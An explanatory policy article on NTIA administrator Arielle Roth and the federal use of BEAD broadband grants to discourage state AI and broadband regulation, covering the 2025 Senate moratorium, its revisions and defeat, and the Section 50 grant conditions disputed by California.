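# Arielle Roth, NTIA and the use of broadband money to limit state AI laws

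## Who Arielle Roth is and what her agency controls

Arielle Roth is a telecommunications lawyer who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), for which Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021 so that states could extend high-speed internet to places without it. Roth's name comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because Republicans in Washington have twice tried to use BEAD grants to discourage states from regulating AI. The first attempt was a proposed moratorium in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The second is a presidential order of December 2025, which NTIA has to help carry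 out.

### From the Hudson Institute to NTIA

Roth grew up in Canada, earned a law degree at McGill University and in July 2015 became a legal fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, according to the questionnaire she filed with the Senate Commerce Committee. She worked there under Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates telephone companies, broadcasters and the commercial airwaves. In about two years she published seventeen articles, alone or with him. Most of them criticize the FCC, usually for exceeding its legal powers, and none mentions AI in its title.

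In September 2017 she joined the FCC, working first in the bureau that deals with wired networks. From September 2018 to January 2021 she advised Mike O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said in a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record (2025) that she spent four years in O'Rielly's office, but by her own dates it was two years and four months. She then worked briefly elsewhere at the FCC and with a House committee before working for Senator Roy Blunt of Missouri. From January 2023 she directed telecommunications policy for Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee, managing a staff of five.

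At a Federalist Society event in June 2024, Roth accused NTIA of loading BEAD with extra-legal requirements and "a woke social agenda". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), she told Senator Ben Ray Luján that she had been speaking as a policy director "reflecting the views of Chairman Cruz". As administrator, she has made much the same complaint in her own name. In her *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Free State Foundation Luncheon* (2025), a speech to a free-market think tank, she blamed "heavy-handed, extralegal social mandates" for BEAD's slow start.

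President Trump sent Roth's nomination to the Senate on February 3, 2025. The Commerce Committee, where she then worked, questioned her on March 27 and advanced her nomination by 15 votes to 13 on April 9, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce advances NTIA nominee Arielle Roth* (2025). The full Senate confirmed her by 52 to 42 on July 23. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat in favor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Confirms Roth to Lead NTIA* (2025). She took the oath on July 30, according to her official biography, NTIA's *Arielle Roth*.

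Roth did not run NTIA when the Senate voted on the moratorium. Adam Cassady was its acting head, as Randall noted in *Arielle Roth confirmed to lead up NTIA by Senate vote*. Roth still worked for Cruz, and a mid-July Broadband Breakfast story, reposted on longform.social, lists her as his telecommunications policy director. Any part she had in the moratorium was as a member of his staff. She may well have worked on it, since the proposal drew on BEAD, which was in her portfolio. But neither Cruz's July 17 speech praising her work nor her official biography connects her with it, and her job title is weak evidence that she drafted any particular clause.

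### What NTIA can and cannot do

In an interview with Daniel Lyons for *State of the Net 2026* (2026), Roth described her agency's role as advancing connectivity and "America's technology leadership". NTIA manages the radio spectrum that federal agencies use for military radar, weather satellites and other purposes, and looks for parts that commercial networks could use instead. It runs broadband grant programs, of which BEAD is by far the largest. It also oversees FirstNet, the national communications network for police and firefighters, and prepares American positions for international bodies that set technical standards.

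NTIA does not regulate companies. Asked about Chinese hacking of phone networks, Roth told the Senate Commerce Committee in written answers that "NTIA does not have regulatory authority" but can help with policy development, advocacy and information sharing. The same limit applies to AI, so NTIA has no general power to license a model, fine a developer or void a state's law. Before Roth arrived, its best-known work on AI was its reports, including one on AI accountability in March 2024, which made recommendations to other parts of the government.

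NTIA's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan are also modest. *Written Statement of Arielle Roth* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee, lists a March 2026 meeting of about 100 participants on the supply problems of American robot makers and a planned follow-up on drones.

### How BEAD money reaches a state

NTIA's power over states comes from its role in the BEAD process, most of which Congress wrote into law in 2021. The U.S. Code section *Grants for broadband deployment* treats the territories and the District of Columbia much like states, so there are 56 recipients. The steps are roughly as follows.

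1. NTIA divides the money by formula. Each state gets a minimum of $100 million (four small territories share one such sum). A tenth of the appropriation follows each state's share of unserved locations in places where building is expensive. The rest, roughly three quarters of the total, follows its share of all unserved locations, so a state with 5 percent of them gets 5 percent of that pot. A location counts as unserved if it lacks reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

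2. The state writes its plans. An initial proposal identifies the eligible homes and businesses, and local governments, nonprofits and internet providers can challenge the list. The state then runs a competition among companies that want to build, and sets out in a final proposal how it will spend its allocation. The builders, or the state, normally cover at least 25 percent of a project's cost.

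3. The head of NTIA approves or rejects each proposal. The statute gives her three tests: the spending must fall within a list of permitted uses, be "in the public interest", and serve the purposes of the Act. Approval of the initial proposal releases at least a fifth of the state's money, and approval of the final proposal releases the remainder.

4. The state signs an award agreement and accepts its terms. Only then can it draw on the funds.

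5. The companies build. They have four years from the date of their grant to start offering service, with extensions in some cases.

This process was slow. NTIA announced the allocations on June 30, 2023, ranging from $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). By mid-January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, only Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada had approved final proposals. In May 2026, four and a half years after the law passed, Roth went to Ogallala, Nebraska, to celebrate one of the first connections. She told the House subcommittee that by the end of June 2026, NTIA had approved the final proposals of 54 states and territories, and that 52 had signed their award agreements.

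### The rewrite that left $21 billion over

The Trump administration changed BEAD's rules after the first approvals but before the first connections. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opened a review of BEAD in March 2025. On June 6, about eight weeks before Roth took office, NTIA issued its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025). NTIA uses policy notices to set or change BEAD's rules, and it called these changes the Benefit of the Bargain.

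The notice ended the preference for fiber-optic cable, so that satellite and fixed wireless providers (which beam a signal to an antenna on the house) could compete wherever they met the law's speed requirements. It removed seven sets of requirements that NTIA had added under Biden, including rules on labor practices, climate resilience and net neutrality. It required states to remove from their lists places that already had adequate service from certain wireless providers. It also required every state to hold a new round of bidding, including the three that had already finished, whose approvals NTIA cancelled. All the states had 90 days to submit final proposals.

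Roth was wary of that last step as a nominee. When Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked whether making states start again would be fast or efficient, Roth told the Senate Commerce Committee that "seemingly" it would not, though she thought a short delay to correct the previous administration's mistakes would be worthwhile. She also wrote that she was not aware of a specific provision in the 2021 law that let NTIA withdraw an approval. In office she has defended the rewrite without these reservations, credited it to Lutnick and pressed for further cuts. NTIA's scrutiny reduced the District of Columbia's proposed spending of $70,000 per location by 90 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Chief Credited Program Overhaul for $21 Billion in BEAD Savings* (2026).

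The new bids were much cheaper. Fiber's share of the planned locations fell from about 80 percent to 62 percent by June 2026, and satellites will now serve about a quarter. Builders also put up more of their own money, nearly $12 billion or about 40 percent of the total cost. The federal share averages $4,765 for each of nearly 4 million locations, or about $19 billion, plus a little more for administrative costs. That leaves over $21 billion, about half the program. BEAD's rules define the money left in a state's allocation after it has paid for its construction projects as non-deployment funds. Roth usually calls these funds the BEAD savings.

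She attributes the whole sum to the Benefit of the Bargain, but I think her own example of Louisiana shows why that is too generous.

Louisiana's allocation was about $1.36 billion. According to figures in her December 2025 speech, the plan NTIA approved under Biden would have cost roughly $720 million, and the plan it approved after the rewrite costs just under $500 million. That leaves the state more than $850 million, but some $630 million would have been left over under the old plan too, so the rewrite accounts for only about a quarter. Louisiana may not be typical, since West Virginia's costs fell by 43 percent between its old plan and its new one. Still, StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, gives a cause of the leftover money besides cheaper technology, which is that other federal programs had already paid to connect many of the places on BEAD's lists.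 The $21 billion is therefore a fair measure of what BEAD construction turned out not to need, but a poor measure of what the rewrite saved.

The 2021 law points toward spending the "savings", although the word also suggests money returning to the Treasury. The U.S. Code lets states spend BEAD grants on construction, on connections for institutions such as schools and libraries, on data collection, mapping and planning, on internet and Wi-Fi equipment or cheaper service in apartment buildings, and on helping people get online, for instance with affordable devices. States may also spend the grants on any use that the head of NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program", which gives Roth wide discretion to add to the list. If a state doesn't use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must divide the remainder among other states with approved final proposals. NTIA may also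 take back money from a state that breaks its duties in distributing the funds, performs badly, or spends wastefully or fraudulently, in addition to any remedies under other laws. None of these provisions mentions a state's AI laws.

Before June 2025, NTIA had approved some states' plans for their non-deployment funds. It cancelled those approvals in the policy notice and promised new guidance. At public listening sessions in early 2026, people suggested uses including workforce training, faster permitting, better emergency communications and internet service at rural airports.

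### Preemption and funding conditions

The federal government can limit state laws through preemption or funding conditions. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, and the state can no longer enforce its rule. A funding condition is a term that a state must accept to receive federal money. If the state declines the money, its law stays valid. The June 2025 policy notice was a funding condition because each state had to comply with it to win approval of its final proposal.

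A dispute from Roth's years at Hudson illustrates the difference. Tennessee and North Carolina had laws limiting how far city-owned broadband networks could expand. The FCC issued an order to preempt those laws, but a federal appeals court reversed it in 2016, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *State of Tenn. v. Fed. Commc'n Comm'n* (2016). Roth and Furchtgott-Roth (2016) welcomed the decision in *Sixth Circuit Protects Federalism from an Overreaching Federal Communications Commission* and endorsed the court's reasoning that an agency can preempt state law only where Congress has clearly intended it.

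Had the FCC won, a city in Tennessee could have extended its network despite the state's limit, and the legislature could not have stopped it. If NTIA had instead offered Tennessee its BEAD allocation, about $813 million, on condition that the state drop the limit, the legislature could have refused. The state would have gone without the money, and the limit would still have bound every city in Tennessee. The pressure that such a condition puts on a state depends on how much the state wants the money. The December 2025 order relies on this kind of pressure, with the non-deployment funds at stake.

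## The 2025 moratorium in Congress and its link to broadband grants

The moratorium began in the House of Representatives in May 2025 as a ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no connection to broadband. Senator Cruz tied it to BEAD in June to satisfy a Senate budget rule, then rewrote it several times that month. The main versions differed in which states they would have applied to and how much BEAD money a state could have lost.

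| Version | Length of ban | States bound | BEAD money a state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, passed May 22 | 10 years | All | None |
| Cruz, June 5 | 10 years | All | Its whole allocation |
| Cruz, June 25 | 10 years | Those receiving further BEAD commitments | Disputed |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | Those taking a share of a new $500 million | Its whole allocation, if it took a share |

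### From a flat ban to a grant condition

House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large tax and spending bill. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, includes the full clause. For ten years, no state or city could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose output would "materially influence or replace human decision making". A tenant-screening score could qualify even if people would not ordinarily call it AI. States could still enforce criminal laws, and the drafters meant to exempt laws that promoted AI or treated it like comparable technology.

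The ban ran into trouble in the Senate because it was part of a budget reconciliation bill. Forty-one senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 of the 100 seats. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule it may not contain provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy purpose. A provision can survive if it is a necessary term or condition of federal spending. The House had paired its ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its own computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought it "strains credulity" to call a nationwide ban a necessary condition of that spending.

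Federal grants to states routinely come with conditions. On June 5, Cruz moved the ban into the 2021 law that created BEAD. He also added $500 million to the program, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. His text, quoted in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), barred NTIA from obligating, or legally committing, any BEAD money to a state that did not comply. The restriction covered all "amounts made available to carry out this section." The text also let NTIA deobligate, or withdraw, grants already awarded.

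This version was still a flat ban, however, because a separate subsection prohibited every "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws, and all 56 BEAD recipients are eligible entities whether or not they take the money. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the measure, makes this point in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), calling the June 5 version "functionally standalone".

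Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advises on whether provisions meet the Byrd rule. After she raised concerns, Cruz revised the text and she cleared it. Her approval was a surprise, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The version Cruz published on June 25 renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it to states that received BEAD commitments after the bill became law. It also reserved $25 million of the new money for NTIA to negotiate bulk-purchase terms with suppliers of AI infrastructure.

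MacDonough reportedly told Cruz on June 26 that the text might break the rules after all, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions* (2025). A narrower draft followed on June 27, and she approved the AI provision again that day.

### The arguments over the pause

Cruz's best argument was that a "single state should not have the power to set AI rules" for the whole country, as his staff wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. Developers usually offer one model nationwide, so a large state with strict rules can in practice set terms for people who have no vote there. His staff also argued that a patchwork of conflicting state rules would hold back American companies, and warned of losing the lead to China. There is also a case for acting early. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI opposed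 the moratorium but grants in *AI Federalism* (2025) that premature rules for a new technology can become hard to undo.

Manufacturers' and retailers' associations backed the pause. White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

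The argument about one state ruling the others applies to laws on how developers build their models, but the moratorium covered far more. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, lists examples in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, including city bans on rent-setting algorithms, rules on deepfakes in election advertising, and a Maryland law that covers only which AI systems the state's own agencies may buy and does not govern anyone in other states.

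Congress also offered nothing to replace the laws it would have suspended. Bullock contrasts the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left alone state laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. He notes that governments had decades of experience with airplanes by 1978. He also thinks the state AI laws in effect at the time of the moratorium proposal placed no significant burden on developers, which weakens the case for urgency.

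In a letter, forty state attorneys general from both parties called the House version "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI". *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a client note by the lawyers Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025), reports that the attorneys general feared for "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", including those giving consumers the right to opt out of some automated decisions. At least 260 state legislators, Republicans and Democrats, also wrote to Congress in protest.

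Child-safety advocates were also worried because Cruz had dropped the House's exception for criminal laws. Alvarez gives the example of Utah, which might have been unable to enforce its statute extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

### The five-year compromise

Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson and Josh Hawley opposed the original moratorium. If they and every Democrat voted to remove it, only one more Republican vote would be needed. Blackburn wanted to protect laws on children's safety and performers' rights, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from imitation.

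On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a new text. It cut the pause to five years and listed the kinds of law states could keep enforcing, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also fixed a drafting oddity in the House text and Cruz's first version. Both had joined the exceptions with "and", so, read literally, they exempted a general consumer law only if its main purpose was to promote AI.

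States could enforce the listed laws only if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". In a commentary posted that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because its costs fall almost entirely on AI companies. The grammar supports their reading, since the qualification follows the whole list. A coalition of more than 130 groups, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that states would have to prove that their child-safety laws met the test. But the amendment left open who had to prove what, so the courts would have had to decide.

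Laws not usually thought of as AI laws were also at risk. Arkansas, for example, has restricted automatic dialing by telemarketers since 1981. Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that such a law would not count as generally applicable because it treats machines differently from human callers.

### Would a state have risked its existing grant?

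Cruz presented the June 25 version as a voluntary offer of $500 million, while Cantwell saw it as a threat to all $42.45 billion in BEAD funding. She used Utah as an example. Utah requires some businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, and NTIA had already obligated $317 million in BEAD money to the state.

The state had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell wrote in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that Utah could not do so until it stopped enforcing its AI law, because the new condition covered money obligated for spending by "any other subgrantee". NTIA could also withdraw the $317 million and offer it again with the moratorium as a condition.

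Cruz's office replied that "all BEAD funds have been obligated" and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

On the June 25 text, Cantwell had the better argument. Although BEAD funds were already obligated, the same bill let NTIA deobligate them, and nothing in the clause confined that power to the new money. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that it "clearly and unambiguously" reached the full $42.45 billion. But they did not go as far as Cantwell. In their reading, the pause did not bind a state that accepted no new commitments, so such a state could not violate it. The state would be exposed only if NTIA first withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then re-awarded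 it on the new terms.

On the day Cruz released the text, Commerce Secretary Lutnick posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional program could do that only if practically every state joined, so his post made it harder to believe that the program was voluntary.

The June 29 compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), addressed most of Cantwell's original objections. It froze only "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", the new $500 million. A state had to certify compliance only "if obligated any funds" from that sum, and NTIA could punish a violation only under the same condition. These clauses therefore did not affect a state that declined the new money.

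If a state accepted the extra funds and then broke the pause, NTIA could "deobligate grant funds awarded to an eligible entity", and the drafters did not limit those funds to the new ones. Cruz's office in effect conceded this on June 30. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025), in Broadband Breakfast, reports the office's position that states could lose existing BEAD money only if they took the extra funds.

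After the $25 million set-aside, $475 million remained for the states. If NTIA had divided it in the same proportions as BEAD, Utah would have risked $317 million to receive roughly $3.5 million. A careful governor might well have refused, and if enough others had done the same, the pause would have suspended few laws.

Cantwell answered that Lutnick could make refusal impossible by assigning the new money to states and rejecting any broadband plan that left it out. The amendment did not explicitly give him that power or rule it out. It contained no procedure for declining the money, and every state was then preparing a new plan for NTIA's approval. Her fear was a reasonable prediction of how the department might behave, but she overstated what the text said.

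The final text also went beyond an ordinary funding condition by forbidding participating states to enforce their AI laws. Bullock and Arnold thought companies could probably rely on that prohibition in court, so a state could have lost a case against an AI developer even if NTIA had taken no action on its grant. In a separate memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this also violated budget rules, because a right for outsiders to sue is not a necessary condition of a grant.

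### The 99 to 1 vote

The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew her support on June 30, saying the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should pass national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before blocking state laws.

During the overnight session that followed, Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" had the other side not backed out. He withdrew it, which left the ten-year version in the bill. He suggested removing that version by voice vote because many colleagues would rather not have their votes recorded, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Her amendment, which Cantwell cosponsored, passed 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

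Cruz himself must have voted to strike his own provision, so the count is a poor measure of senators' views on preemption. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep a provision that was certain to lose. Alvarez, who was glad to see the moratorium fail, attributes its defeat to the way Cruz had contorted it to fit the budget rules and denies that nearly all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. Blackburn allowed for preemption in her statement once federal protections exist, and Cantwell said after the vote that she wanted a national framework for AI. Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily was also never tested. The Senate would not pass that text that night, but it is unknown how many senators would have accepted a better one.

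### Roth and the moratorium

Roth is not known to have taken a public position on the moratorium during the weeks of debate, when she was still on Cruz's staff. AI came up at her nomination hearing in March, according to the law firm Akin's *Roth Confirmation Hearing Shines Spotlight on Broadband Access and Spectrum Issues*. But House Republicans did not propose the moratorium until May, so the hearing does not show her view of it.

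Roth would have had a large part in carrying out the compromise, which gave the "Assistant Secretary" the power to withdraw grants. The Senate confirmed her to that post three weeks after the vote.

### Later attempts in Congress

Cruz promised to bring the moratorium back and included it in an AI framework he released in September 2025. In November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. As an ordinary bill, it needs 60 Senate votes, including at least seven Democrats, but it doesn't have to pass the Byrd rule, so the House leaders had no procedural reason to involve BEAD. They had published no text when Bullock wrote about the attempt on November 24, so it is unclear whether they planned to use broadband money anyway.

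That effort failed too, and Trump signed the December 2025 order, which again used BEAD funding as leverage but without new legislation. The White House also promised Congress a proposal for a national standard. Kratsios gave a House subcommittee few details in January, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal AI programs into law. As described, the draft would preempt state laws whether or not states accepted a grant. Blackburn has also been talking with the White House about federal legislation. Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026,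 so Trump's order was still what tied BEAD money to those laws.

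## Roth's case against state rules, from broadband to AI

Roth made her fullest argument against state regulation on October 28, 2025, three months after she took office. The argument concerned internet providers, and she made it at the Hudson Institute, where she had returned to discuss keeping BEAD projects from failing. In her *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at the Hudson Institute* (2025), she objected to state rate regulation, which limits the prices providers may charge, and to state net neutrality rules, which stop them from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging sites for faster delivery.

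Roth reasons that rural networks are expensive and that companies struggle to finance them unless they can predict costs and revenue. She argued that rate regulation raises operating costs and deters investors. State net neutrality rules, she said, "create a patchwork of conflicting regulations that raise compliance costs and deter investment". A provider under these pressures has less capital for the most remote homes and may move what it has to cheaper, safer markets. At worst, it defaults on its BEAD project and the community doesn't get the network.

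Roth therefore announced that a state that accepts BEAD money must exempt BEAD providers from both kinds of rule everywhere they operate in the state, including places where they receive no grant. Suppose a company serves two million city households and wins a grant to connect 500 farms. The state could no longer enforce its net neutrality law against that company in the cities or on the farms.

The idea predates Roth's tenure. In June 2025, NTIA officials told a California legislator that her bill requiring affordable broadband plans would endanger the state's $1.86 billion allocation, according to *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*, an article from Community Networks, a group that favors locally owned networks. The legislator dropped the bill in July, before Roth was sworn in.

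### From the speech to the contract

NTIA (2025) put the exemption into BEAD's general terms on November 18, as Section 50. The written version lasts much longer than the one Roth described at Hudson, which would apply during a provider's period of performance, roughly the four years it has to build. Section 50 applies through the "federal interest period", which for most construction projects runs for ten years after the year the grant closes. A company that closes out its project in 2027 would keep the exemption until the end of 2037. Section 50 also covers the provider's affiliates and counts a ban on data caps as a net neutrality rule.

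States must copy the clause word for word into their contracts with providers. NTIA calls the exemption "an enforceable contractual right" in *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a notice to providers headed "Protect Your Rights", and asks them to report any state that leaves it out. A provider could therefore enforce the clause against a state without waiting for NTIA to act. Bullock and Arnold thought AI companies could have done something similar under the last version of the Senate moratorium.

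Only a few states had laws that the condition affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2025) lists California, Oregon, Washington and Maine among those with net neutrality laws, and New York as the only state with a price cap, which limits what large providers can charge low-income households to $20 a month. In spring 2026, New York's broadband office still insisted that all providers must obey state law, including the price cap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*.

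### Did NTIA have the power to do this?

Roth told her Hudson audience that the 2021 law "explicitly prohibits regulating the rates charged for broadband service". She did not mention that the provision denies NTIA the authority to regulate rates but does not limit the states.

Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel, raised a broader objection in comments to Community Networks. Two federal appeals courts have held that states can regulate broadband unless some federal authority preempts them, and she saw no such authority here, "particularly for the provision of service outside of BEAD locations". The Supreme Court has twice declined to intervene against New York's price cap.

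These rulings don't quite settle the matter, because they concern federal law displacing a state's rules without its consent, whereas Section 50 is a promise a state makes in return for a grant. Weiner accepts that NTIA has considerable discretion over grant terms. Her remaining objection, a serious one, is that NTIA still needs authority from Congress to ask for this particular promise.

NTIA relies mainly on a clause that lets it issue guidance to ensure that BEAD projects are "timely and effective". This is a reasonable basis for terms about the funded projects, since a bankrupt provider will not finish its network. To justify applying its terms statewide, the agency argues that compliance costs in the cities could weaken the whole company, and that a company working under two sets of rules might raise everyone's prices to cover the added cost. It adds that Congress could not have meant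 states to do what NTIA itself may not. That last argument turns a limit on the agency into a limit on the states. It is also hard to reconcile with Congress's requirement, in the same statute, that BEAD providers offer a low-cost plan to eligible subscribers.

Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the FCC, left the legal analysis to others but found the policy odd. He told Community Networks that NTIA was imposing "non-statutory requirements" after criticizing the Biden administration for doing the same. Roth had made that criticism many times, and in 2016 she had praised a court for holding the FCC to what Congress had clearly authorized.

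### The evidence on costs

In her Hudson speech, Roth did not estimate what a state net neutrality law costs a provider. Her one historical example of failed projects, the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, was about slow permits and waits for access to utility poles. She did not name any provider that had defaulted because of a price cap or a net neutrality rule.

NTIA cites three studies in Section 50. The most relevant, by Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues, used data from OECD countries and found that net neutrality rules had a "significant and strong negative impact on fiber investments". If that is right, it supports Roth's claim that such rules deter building. But a comparison of countries does not test her argument that a patchwork of different rules within one country adds costs. A uniform national net neutrality law would remove the patchwork but, on Briglauer's evidence, would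 still reduce investment.

The timing of the bids is also a problem for Roth's argument. By her own account, participation "surged" in the Benefit of the Bargain round, and companies made those bids before she announced the exemption. State broadband laws evidently did not keep large numbers of them away. She could answer that she is worried about defaults years later, which no one can yet measure.

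The case for covering a provider's whole service area is weaker still. Roth warned that rules elsewhere in a state would push providers to take resources from BEAD areas to support their other operations. But if a state exempted only the BEAD areas, new investment there would become more attractive relative to the rest of the state. Her argument holds only if providers are so short of money that losses elsewhere would stop their work in BEAD areas. That may be true of some small providers, but it is harder to believe of the largest ones.

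### California accepts the money and disputes the terms

California stood to lose the most from the exemption and was the last state to accept its award. NTIA approved the state's plan in July 2026, with $1.42 billion to connect 270,571 locations, according to Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site.

In September, Barbara van Schewick of Stanford Law School urged the state to challenge the condition in court before signing. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) wrote that the laws at stake cover affordability and public safety as well as net neutrality. She recalled the Mendocino Complex Fire of 2018, when Verizon slowed the mobile connection that Santa Clara County firefighters were using to coordinate crews and vehicles.

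Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. That would be more than eleven times the grant, but it is an opponent's upper estimate and depends on how providers would behave once the rules no longer bound them.

California announced on November 3 that it would take the money. It still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone who asks, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. The state's utilities commission sent the Commerce Department a letter calling the terms vague and denying that they override state law. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public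 Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration gave the letter little weight. NTIA maintains that the award terms still control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

The letter probably does not change the agreement by itself. California also cannot soften the exemption in its contracts with providers, because under NTIA's *BEAD FAQs V21* (2026) the program's rules prevail over any contract that departs from them. The exemption would be tested if the state tried to enforce its net neutrality law against a BEAD provider. The provider would cite its contract, and California would have to persuade a court that the clause does not cover that law or that NTIA had no power to require the clause.

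Still, the condition can work without a court ruling on it. Weiner predicted that states might not sue even with a strong claim, because of the money at stake and the delays they had already faced. The California price-cap bill died after a warning from NTIA officials, months before Section 50 existed.

### What Roth has said about AI

Roth's remarks on AI are mostly about technology and foreign competition. At the Brookings Institution on February 12, 2026, her host, Nicol Turner Lee, asked about her hopes for AI and whether it would reach her desk. Roth said it already had. Broadband networks increasingly use AI to run efficiently, she explained, and AI needs broadband to reach its users, so the two are "inherently related". She then described NTIA's tasks under the AI Action Plan, which include helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-source AI, as well as the work on robots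 and drones. She does not discuss state AI laws in the transcript, Brookings' *A Conversation with NTIA Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth* (2026).

Roth had a second chance to bring up state AI laws in the same conversation, when Turner Lee asked about the non-deployment funds. Two months earlier, the December 2025 order had told NTIA to deny those funds to states with onerous AI laws. Roth talked instead about measurable results, avoiding waste and the public's many suggestions. Her remark to Brookings that NTIA did not want states to impose "regulatory experiments" was about rules for BEAD providers.

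Roth came closest to a patchwork argument about AI on February 25, in her *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute* (2026). She was talking about foreign governments' speech laws, including the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and her main complaint was that they export censorship to Americans. Platforms "cannot realistically operate under dozens of conflicting speech codes", she said, so they apply the most restrictive one to everybody. Senator Cruz's staff had made a similar point about a single state setting AI rules for the country. But the First Amendment already limits how American states can regulate speech, so we cannot infer from Roth's remarks what she thinks of, say, a state law on AI in hiring.

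In July she told the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that "top-down global governance" could slow innovation in both AI and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. In *The Lesson of 250 Years of American Communications*, Roth (2026) drew on a long history of officials failing to predict which technology would win. This argument for regulators to be modest could be used against many state AI laws, but also against a single national rule, since a mistake in that rule would affect the whole country.

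Roth does not argue directly against differing state AI laws in any of these speeches or in the written statement she gave the House subcommittee in June 2026, although she answered questions about AI laws that month. She may have made the argument in an interview or a post, but the patchwork passage from Hudson is not an example of it. Her agency has to carry out the White House's order, but this alone does not show that she shares the White House's reasons.

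### Does the argument carry over?

Others have made a similar argument about AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI services inherently cross state lines and that small developers are least able to keep up with many different laws. He wants Congress to set a national policy and has proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules. His case, like Cruz's, is strongest against state laws on how developers build their models.

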